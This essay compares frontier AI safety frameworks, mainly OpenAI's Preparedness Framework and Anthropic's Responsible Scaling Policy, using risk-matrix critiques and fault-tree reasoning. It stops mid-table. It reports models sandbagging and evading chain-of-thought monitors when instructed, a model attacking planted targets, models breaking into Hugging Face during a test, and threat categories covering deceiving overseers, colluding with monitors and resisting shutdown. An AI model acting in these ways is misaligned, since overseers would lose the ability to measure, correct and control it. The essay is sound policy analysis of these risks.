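# Do Frontier AI Companies' Safety Frameworks Diagnose Risks or Only List Them?

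## What separates a diagnosis of risks from a list of them

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company states which severe risks from its most capable models it watches for, how it tests for them, and what it will do if the results are bad. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) defines frameworks as company policies that outline risk management practices and justify the belief that those practices keep risk acceptable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and a company first piloted such a policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (*Common Elements of Frontier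 AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

Most of these frameworks start with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a particular harm, by what steps, and with what result. The company then works out what a model would have to be able to do for the harm to happen this way, and sets that as a capability threshold. Magic, a developer of coding models, sets its threshold for biological weapons at the point where a non-expert with the model's help can synthesise a viable pandemic agent. The company tests whether a model is near the threshold. If it is, the framework calls for safeguards, such as monitoring how the model is used and protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). Nine of the twelve frameworks also give conditions under which the company will halt deployment. The most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattack,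 and the automation of AI research itself, though each company has its own rule for which threat models it includes.

### Registers and the risk matrix

A risk register is an older, plainer document that lists what might go wrong for a project or an organisation, often with a score and a named owner for each entry. People keep it so that nobody overlooks anything. The score usually comes from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Its cells are coloured, typically green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, found public bodies using such grids for highway construction, terrorism, drinking water and disease outbreaks. Matrices are appealing because they are quick to fill in and seem to work where data are scarce.

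Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that a colour-coded risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, so their ratings depend on the severity of each spill, which makes the first leak medium and the second high. But an ounce five times an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, so the leak with the lower rating loses five times as much fuel.

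Risk matrices do worse when frequent hazards are mild and severe hazards are rare, as one would expect wherever people have already worked to prevent disasters. Cox built a counterexample on a grid of four cells. Probability and impact each run from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5. The low-low cell is green, the high-high cell is red, and the two mixed cells are yellow. Every hazard in the example satisfies probability = 0.75 − impact. A hazard with impact 0.1 and probability 0.65 falls in a yellow cell, and its risk (probability times impact) is 0.065. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales falls in the green cell, and its risk is about 0.14. Every green hazard on this line carries at least as much risk as any yellow one. Cox concluded that matrices can be "worse than useless" because a manager in this situation would set better priorities by tossing a coin.

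Different colours would not fix this, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the geometry clearly. All points with the same risk n lie on the curve probability = n / impact, which slopes downwards. Cell borders run only horizontally and vertically, so they cannot follow such a curve, and neighbouring cells always overlap in the risks they contain. Cox therefore required only that every point in a red cell carry more risk than every point in a green one. Under this weaker condition, a red cell and a green cell cannot share an edge, because the equal-risk curve through the middle of the edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. By a similar argument, no red cell can be in the bottom row or the left-hand column.

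Cox added two more conditions. A small rise in probability and impact should not move a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the two extremes. Only one three-colour pattern is then allowed on a three-by-three grid: green along the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow everywhere else.

A matrix that obeys Cox's rules colours everything in its bottom row, the lowest band of likelihood, green, even a catastrophe. A designer who breaks the rules to show unlikely catastrophes in red will also turn some trivial risks red. This is awkward for documents about rare and extreme harm. It suggests that a coarse grid is the wrong tool for assessing such harms, though they can still be important.

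It is less settled how much the flaw matters in everyday use. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a risk matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can pass on, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about, but the matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, although its green band spanned a thousandfold range of risk. To produce an inversion, they had to add four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They would use the matrix to prompt discussion, but not to make the decision. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the oil-industry papers it examined coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Weather services have a similar problem, and *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and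 Wilke, 2025) proposes a fix.

### What a diagnosis adds

Even if every other flaw in the risk matrix were fixed, it would still score each risk separately. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk management, which states that a matrix cannot aggregate risks, so no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one. The matrix also has no place to record that two risks share a cause.

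An account that does record such things is a diagnosis, in a sense that comes partly from business strategy. In *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy*, Richard Rumelt (2011) argues that a leader's work is to find the one or two critical issues in a situation and concentrate effort on them. His McKinsey Quarterly article, *The perils of bad strategy*, divides a good strategy into a diagnosis, a guiding policy and a set of coherent actions. The diagnosis explains the nature of the challenge and simplifies the situation by identifying which aspects are critical. A long list of tasks does not do this, however good the items are. Rumelt's example is a small American city whose strategic plan contained 47 strategies and 178 action items.

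The same article describes International Harvester, a maker of farm machinery and trucks. Its 1979 corporate plan combined plans from five divisions, each with detailed targets for market share and costs. The plan did not mention the company's inefficient organisation of work or its labour relations, which Rumelt calls the worst in American industry. Those two problems had held profit margins at about half of competitors' for years. After a six-month strike, the company began to fall apart. The divisions had each listed their own problems but left out the ones they shared.

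Safety engineers have more exact terms for the same idea. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) hold that asking about a risk means asking three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They call the same set without the probabilities a hazard. By this definition, a catalogue that describes dangers and how bad they would be, but not how likely they are, lists hazards and does not yet describe risk.

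Kaplan and Garrick also object to multiplying probability by consequence. The product can give a frequent nuisance the same score as a rare disaster, even though the two call for different responses. They prefer a curve that shows how likely the damage is to reach or exceed each level.

Triplets show how much each scenario matters, but not which scenarios share a cause. Engineers use fault trees to find shared causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes the method. The analyst starts from one undesired outcome, the top event, and works backwards, identifying the immediate causes at each step. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins them when all of them have to occur together. The finished tree yields the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic failures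 that bring about the top event. It also yields measures of importance, such as how far the probability of the top event would fall if one basic failure never happened, which managers can use to decide where to spend money.

A common cause is a failure that makes several listed harms more likely at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues use "common cause failure" more strictly, for a hidden dependency that the analyst has not drawn in the fault tree, such as a maintenance error that leaves several valves in the wrong position. The wider sense suits AI companies better, since a company may rely on one monitoring system or one security team to control many risks, whether or not its analysis shows that dependency. Omitting common causes matters under either definition because it can make the top event look much less probable than it is, according to the NASA manual.

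According to the manual, engineers can't get a fault tree by joining up the entries of a good list. Some have tried this with lists of failure modes and their effects, but the resulting trees are misleading, because whoever made the list chose the starting causes without a structure that shows which are necessary, which are sufficient and which repeat one another. Such a list is still useful for checking a tree that someone has built from the top down.

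A safety framework can have the same gap. A company may write an excellent threat model for each risk, tracing the path from a capability to a harm, but never examine where the threat models overlap.

### Three harms and one monitor

A small invented case shows what is at stake. A company faces three harms, worth 100, 200 and 500 units of loss. In any year the events that could trigger them have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%. A trigger leads to harm only if the company's monitoring also fails, which happens with a probability of 20%, independently of the triggers. The expected loss in a year is

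0.2 × (0.10 × 100 + 0.05 × 200 + 0.02 × 500) = 0.2 × 30 = 6 units.

Each harm contributes 2 of the 6. If a register scores entries by likelihood times direct harm, the three harms get equal scores and "weak monitoring" ranks last, because a monitoring failure by itself hurts nobody.

| Entry | Yearly probability | Direct harm | Register score | Saved by removing it | Saved by halving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
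| Harm A | 10% | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Harm B | 5% | 200 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Harm C | 2% | 500 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Weak monitoring | 20% | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Halving the rate of monitoring failure saves 3 units, more than eliminating any one of the harms. A fault tree with "some serious harm occurs" as its top event shows why. It has three minimal cut sets, and each pairs a trigger with the failure of monitoring.

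The result does not depend on the 20% figure. Halving the monitoring failure always saves half the total loss, so it saves more than removing any single harm that makes up less than half of the total. If harm C rises from 500 to 2,500 units, the expected loss becomes 14, and removing C saves 10 while halving the monitoring failure saves only 7. A diagnosis can therefore be that one harm dominates and deserves most of the effort, as long as someone has checked.

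The best choice also depends on cost. In the original case, if better monitoring costs more than one and a half times as much as removing a harm, removing the harm reduces risk more for the same money. This comparison can't be made from the numbers in the table alone, which is one reason Cox denies that risk ratings alone can guide how resources are allocated.

The average also hides how often harms occur together. Suppose that a monitoring failure lasts the whole year and that the triggers are independent of one another. If the harms share one monitor, two or more of them occur in the same year about once in 640 years. If each harm has its own separate monitor with the same 20% failure rate, the expected loss is still 6, but such a year comes only about once in 3,100 years. Kaplan and Garrick's curve shows this nearly fivefold difference, but the expected loss does not.

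### Completeness and selection

The example favours diagnosis because all its harms are known in advance. In practice nobody knows every harm, which is the best argument for long lists. Kaplan and Garrick describe this argument as a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents. The critic reasoned that the possible scenarios are infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts have failed to imagine. Krisper lists incompleteness among the few defects that numerical methods share with coloured grids, and considers it hard to fix in either.

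Kaplan and Garrick made two replies. First, the limitation applies equally to every option, including not building reactors, so it cannot by itself favour one over another. Second, an analyst can add a row called "other" to the table and estimate its probability from the evidence, including the fact that no unlisted scenario has occurred so far. This turns a vague worry into a number that people can dispute. The second reply is fair for an industry with decades of operation, but that absence is weak evidence for a technology with a short record.

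Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks and found that most score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The frameworks concentrate on categories fixed beforehand, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Even a careful ranking of known risks gives no protection against a risk it leaves out, which a broader list might have included.

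Attention, however, is limited. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) observe that people have to make decisions before they have complete information because time is short. They imagine a well-funded Professor Jones, who starts with a relevant question but follows one fascinating problem to the next, moving further from what the decision requires. At the deadline, Jones lacks essential facts that the same effort could have supplied. They recommend deciding which information is relevant to the decision before collecting any. Krisper similarly notes that if every risk in a register has high priority, the priority column contains no information.

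Vesely and colleagues also distinguish a correct decision, which was sound given the information available at the time, from a good one, which turned out well. An event that a company ranked low may therefore happen without showing that the ranking was unreasonable, but this defense applies only if the company had reasons for the ranking.

The two demands conflict less than they seem to. A long list can provide candidate risks for a diagnosis and help check it for omissions, much as NASA's engineers use lists of failure modes to check a fault tree. But a list alone cannot establish which risks should come first. An organisation that has only a list will still set priorities through its budgets and launch dates, without writing down why.

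### Four questions for any risk document

A reader can tell a diagnosis of risks from a list of them by asking four questions, which apply equally to a company's framework, a public register or a statute.

1. **What admits a risk to the document?** The rule might be a level of severity, a legal duty, or simply that someone has published a paper on the danger. It fixes what the document leaves out, so it matters whether the authors state it.

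2. **How do the authors rank the risks?** They may give scores or tiers. More often the ranking is implicit, and shows only in which risks lead to compulsory safeguards and which lead to further study.

3. **What causal pathways do they give?** A separate threat model for each harm is a partial answer. A fuller one also identifies the common causes, as a fault tree would, and makes clear which failures several harms depend on.

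4. **Does the ranking change decisions?** If one risk stands above another, the company should spend, delay or stop differently because of it. Where the response would be the same in any order, the document is a catalogue with numbers attached.

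## How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework selects risks

The first version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in each category, both before and after safeguards, and kept the grades on a scorecard. It also planned a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers outside the four categories.

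OpenAI replaced the beta in April 2025. It dropped the low and medium grades because they had not affected how it ran the framework, and it stopped re-running capability tests on models with safeguards added, a method it now called flawed. It also removed the workstream for unknown unknowns but did not mention this in its list of changes. OpenAI still promises to review the categories periodically, or when significant new information comes in.

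OpenAI promised a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" when it announced the new version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). To keep that promise, it must first diagnose which risks matter most.

### Five criteria

Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

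1. *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* A plausible threat model in this area ends in severe harm.
4. *Net new.* Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at that scale, with those actors or at that cost.
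5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

None of the five criteria concerns how likely the harm is. A plausible risk needs a pathway, but that pathway can be very improbable. By Kaplan and Garrick's definition, the criteria therefore select hazards. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it decides whether the safeguards for a particular release are good enough.

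Measurability differs from the other criteria because it depends on the state of testing, not on how bad the harm would be. A danger could be the worst one OpenAI faces and still fail this criterion because nobody knows how to test for it. Including the criterion makes practical sense, since the framework compares test results with thresholds and OpenAI can't apply a threshold to something it can't measure. But that is a reason to handle unmeasurable risks by some other method, not a reason to give them less attention.

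The net-new criterion includes harms that some actors could already cause. States could make biological weapons long before 2021, but a novice could not, so a model that lets a novice do it creates a new risk. The fixed date also allows the criterion to cover risks that grow gradually. If OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, a series of small steps could add up to a large danger without any single step counting as new.

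OpenAI does let the baseline change when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly enough for people to correct them. Persuasion, one of the four original categories, did not fit the criteria, and OpenAI removed it in this version.

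### Tracked Categories

Three areas met OpenAI's selection criteria. OpenAI calls them Tracked Categories and gives each one two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical | Safeguards required at High |
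|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
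| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Security controls |

In all three rows, OpenAI must "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

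OpenAI runs automated tests to check whether a model may have reached a threshold, and it sets in advance the score on each test that would suggest this. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results along with other evidence and can ask for deeper study. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

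OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI used to check whether Astra had reached High in biology. Astra scored about 56% on 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, compared with 31% for a virologist at roughly the 80th percentile. The model passed the preset score on two of the other three tests, but on one of those two only after OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution.

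The tests for Critical in biology are less settled, and a risk can evidently count as "measurable" even when the measurements are quite approximate. OpenAI asks models, for instance, how single mutations change the function of a human protein, as a stand-in for the ability to design dangerous organisms. OpenAI says setting the threshold scores for three of these tests was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

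### Research Categories

OpenAI places five Research Categories below the Tracked Categories. They could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI develops threat models and tests for them and names a potential response for each.

| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, enough for a High-level harm such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
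| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety or capability tests than in real use | Find a testing method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound on the true score |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Turn it into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with the models that monitor it, or sabotage safeguards | Require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
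| Nuclear and Radiological | Help someone to create a radiological threat or to develop or obtain a nuclear one | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats down from the original list because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can study the risk fully in the open. It also cites physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

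OpenAI gives two general reasons for placing capabilities in the lower tier. Some need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm, but further progress in them could weaken the safeguards that OpenAI relies on for the Tracked Categories. This second reason is almost a definition of a common cause. OpenAI saw that some capabilities make several other risks worse at once, but it put them in the tier it watches less closely.

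### Common causes in the lower tier

The framework depends on a sequence in which OpenAI tests a model, compares the results with a threshold, adds safeguards if necessary, and then decides whether to deploy. Sandbagging makes the tests unreliable, and a model that undermines safeguards weakens the protection that the tests are supposed to trigger. Either one would make biological, cyber and self-improvement risks all harder to control, so both resemble the weak monitoring in the earlier example of three harms.

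Any filter applied to risks one at a time will tend to rank such failures low. Sandbagging does not directly kill anyone, so it fits poorly with the criteria on severe and immediate harm, however much damage it makes possible elsewhere.

However, OpenAI applied the filter less strictly to self-improvement. Faster AI research doesn't directly injure anyone either. The danger OpenAI describes is that new capabilities and risks would emerge too quickly for its oversight to identify and control them, which is again a common cause. Self-improvement is also hard to measure. OpenAI calls the acceleration "hard-to-track", and one of its two signs of Critical capability is a fivefold speed-up that has already lasted for months. OpenAI was probably right to track self-improvement, but the same reasoning seems to justify tracking Undermining Safeguards too.

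Placing sandbagging in the lower tier is defensible. A model that can do nothing dangerous is harmless even if it sandbags, so it makes sense for OpenAI to tie its responses to the Tracked Categories instead of setting a separate threshold for sandbagging. But two of those responses begin only if a model is High or Critical in some Tracked Category, and OpenAI learns whether it is mainly from the tests that a sandbagging model would distort.

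Measurement has also improved since 2025. For the Astra system card, OpenAI told the model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system checked the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, though it had caught nearly all of them from the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

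These experiments measure what Astra can do when instructed. They do not show that it sandbags of its own accord, and when OpenAI merely told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it did not hide its sandbagging. Still, the experiments are at least as precise as the biology tests, and they bear on OpenAI's conclusions in the same document that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement. For the Critical biology tests, OpenAI also used a version of the model trained not to refuse requests, which addresses open refusals but not hidden underperformance. Astra fell far short of the threshold on most of those tests, but on one, about a virus used in gene therapy, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

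### Safeguards against misalignment

The framework's clearest causal reasoning is in its cybersecurity row. OpenAI notes that a model that can act on its own for long periods and get past sandboxing (the isolation of a program from other systems) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". OpenAI is identifying one failure that affects every other risk on its list, as engineers do in fault tree analysis.

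Because of this reasoning, cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category in which reaching High by itself calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting in ways its developers did not intend. These safeguards apply to large-scale use inside OpenAI, where a model may work close to the company's own code and security systems.

A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only security controls, which mostly protect it from theft and intrusion. This is strange, since such a model would do the work of an AI engineer for every researcher in the company and would have many chances to interfere with safeguards. If it also had long-range autonomy, OpenAI might require a report on misalignment, but long-range autonomy is a Research Category, for which OpenAI has not yet set firm rules.

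The framework gives five arguments OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. The model may be unable to act autonomously, it may reliably hold human values, or it may reliably follow instructions that rule out the harm. People and other AI systems may also oversee it well enough to stop it, or the surrounding system may leave it no way to act. OpenAI asks for "one or more" of these for each known route to harm, so a single argument could be enough.

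OpenAI also notes that it can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, which saves work. But if every case relies on the same monitoring system, a flaw in that system weakens them all. The framework does not require anyone to look for such overlaps.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, wrote in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that version 2 was clearly better than the beta. He thought its structure was more sensible and was glad that it featured misalignment during internal use prominently. But he also called it "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for misalignment. He objected, among other things, that OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that safeguards work, so the framework doesn't commit it to much. The text supports this objection, since it requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" a risk but gives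 no acceptable probability of severe harm and leaves the judgement to OpenAI's own leaders.

OpenAI defends the narrow scope of the Preparedness Framework by saying that the framework is only one part of its safety work. The rest covers many harms that are less severe, and OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This is a fair answer to someone who wants a longer list, but it does not justify where the framework places sandbagging or Undermining Safeguards, because these matter on account of the severe risks that the framework exists to control.

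### Astra, the first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. No earlier OpenAI model had gone above High in this category. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

The evidence came from automated tests and expert assessments. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that it had learned about some of the flaws in training. OpenAI reports that in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this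 test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

In the expert assessments, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The framework's appendix of example safeguards covers only High. OpenAI had not published the update when Astra arrived, and it had to work out what a Critical standard required while the model was in development.

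Some development continued. On 7 August OpenAI paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the others continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) accurately described this as a slowdown. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, explained that by 18 August the company had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was on hold. Smaller training runs went on.

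According to OpenAI, the two-week pause followed the July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The pause was not a response to the threshold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on how one reads the instruction to halt. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had a complete Critical standard. But the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, and OpenAI can argue that it did so in August and stopped the work that fell short. That reading is probably defensible, but it makes the length of a halt depend on how quickly OpenAI writes its own requirements.

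The designation did change how OpenAI handled Astra. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated the systems that ran it, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist attempts to bypass its refusals. In a test of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

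To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra did in none. OpenAI designed this test after the Hugging Face incident, so it is good evidence about whether a model would repeat that behaviour but weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it had more control over what its chain of thought revealed. When instructed to evade detection, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra followed restrictions on its written reasoning in 93% of cases, up from 48% for GPT-5.6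 Sol. Astra could also do much harder mathematics without writing out its reasoning.

OpenAI justified releasing the model anyway by arguing that these results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. However, the system card describes one experiment in which OpenAI did not ask Astra to hide anything. OpenAI instructed it to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor would read only its reasoning. Astra wrote less, and the monitor missed more of its attacks. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack.

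A model that is harder to monitor is a greater danger in all three Tracked Categories. The framework has no threshold for this, so OpenAI's leaders had to judge how much it mattered.

### The promised revision

OpenAI appears not to have published version 3 of the framework by the start of December 2026. In August it said it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, with help from outside organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

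Several shorter documents have appeared in the meantime. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, goes through the life of a model: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. (The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet legal requirements, did not replace the Preparedness Framework.)

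These documents are organised around defences that many risks have in common. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed safety checks that all leading developers would share, starting with one on how well people can monitor a model. It has not yet proposed a threshold. If a new Preparedness Framework included such a check, its top level would include a cause that many risks share.

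### The four questions

OpenAI states its criteria for selecting risks unusually clearly, so a reader can see why nuclear weapons are in the lower tier and argue about whether they belong there. But two of the criteria, that a risk be measurable and that its harm be immediate or irremediable, can exclude a risk for reasons other than its importance.

OpenAI mostly ranks risks by dividing them into two tiers. It does not say whether biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement matters most within the upper tier. It explicitly compares severity only twice, placing biological threats above chemical ones and nuclear threats above radiological ones. The first comparison has a practical effect because OpenAI uses biological tests to set the level for the whole biological and chemical category.

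OpenAI requires a causal pathway for every Tracked Category, though the published table describes each pathway in only a few sentences. The framework identifies shared causes in several places, including the cybersecurity row and its reasons for having Research Categories, but it does not connect them or estimate how much risk each one accounts for.

The thresholds change decisions, as the delay to Astra showed. The tiers also matter, since a Research Category cannot halt development on its own. But the framework does not rank the Tracked Categories, so it would not help OpenAI choose between two that needed the same engineers or computing power.

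## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy chooses and argues its risks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls, and promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes long arguments about how much risk its models pose, and commits to delaying a model only in a few circumstances.

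### From safety levels to Risk Reports

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that Anthropic had been loosening the levels for some time. In version 2 (October 2024), it replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger only further testing, instead of stronger safeguards. It added a threshold for AI research because a model that sped up this research could bring advances faster than Anthropic could assess them.

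In May 2025 Anthropic used its threat models to narrow ASL-3 security, which protects model weights, by deciding that it did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The weapons threat models depended on many people gaining access to a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to give them that access. The AI research threat model mostly involved sabotage by the model itself, not stolen weights. The causal reasoning is sound, but it was also convenient, because Anthropic released its first models with ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

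In a note of 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3 of the policy followed two weeks later.

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

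In place of fixed levels, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat model, the company must assess the remaining risk, using evidence about what its models can do, how they behave and how well the safeguards work. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the result. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for safety work, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

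### Four thresholds

In version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic sets four capability thresholds and recommends what any frontier developer should be able to argue at each. The last column of the table gives Anthropic's own ratings from its February *Risk Report* (2026).

| Threshold | What the AI system could do | What a developer should be able to argue | Anthropic's risk rating, February 2026 |
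|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace scarce world-class experts, so that a well-funded team could create a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | The same, even for well-funded and well-staffed groups | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
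| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage, where people rely on it heavily, that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | AI systems will not carry out such sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
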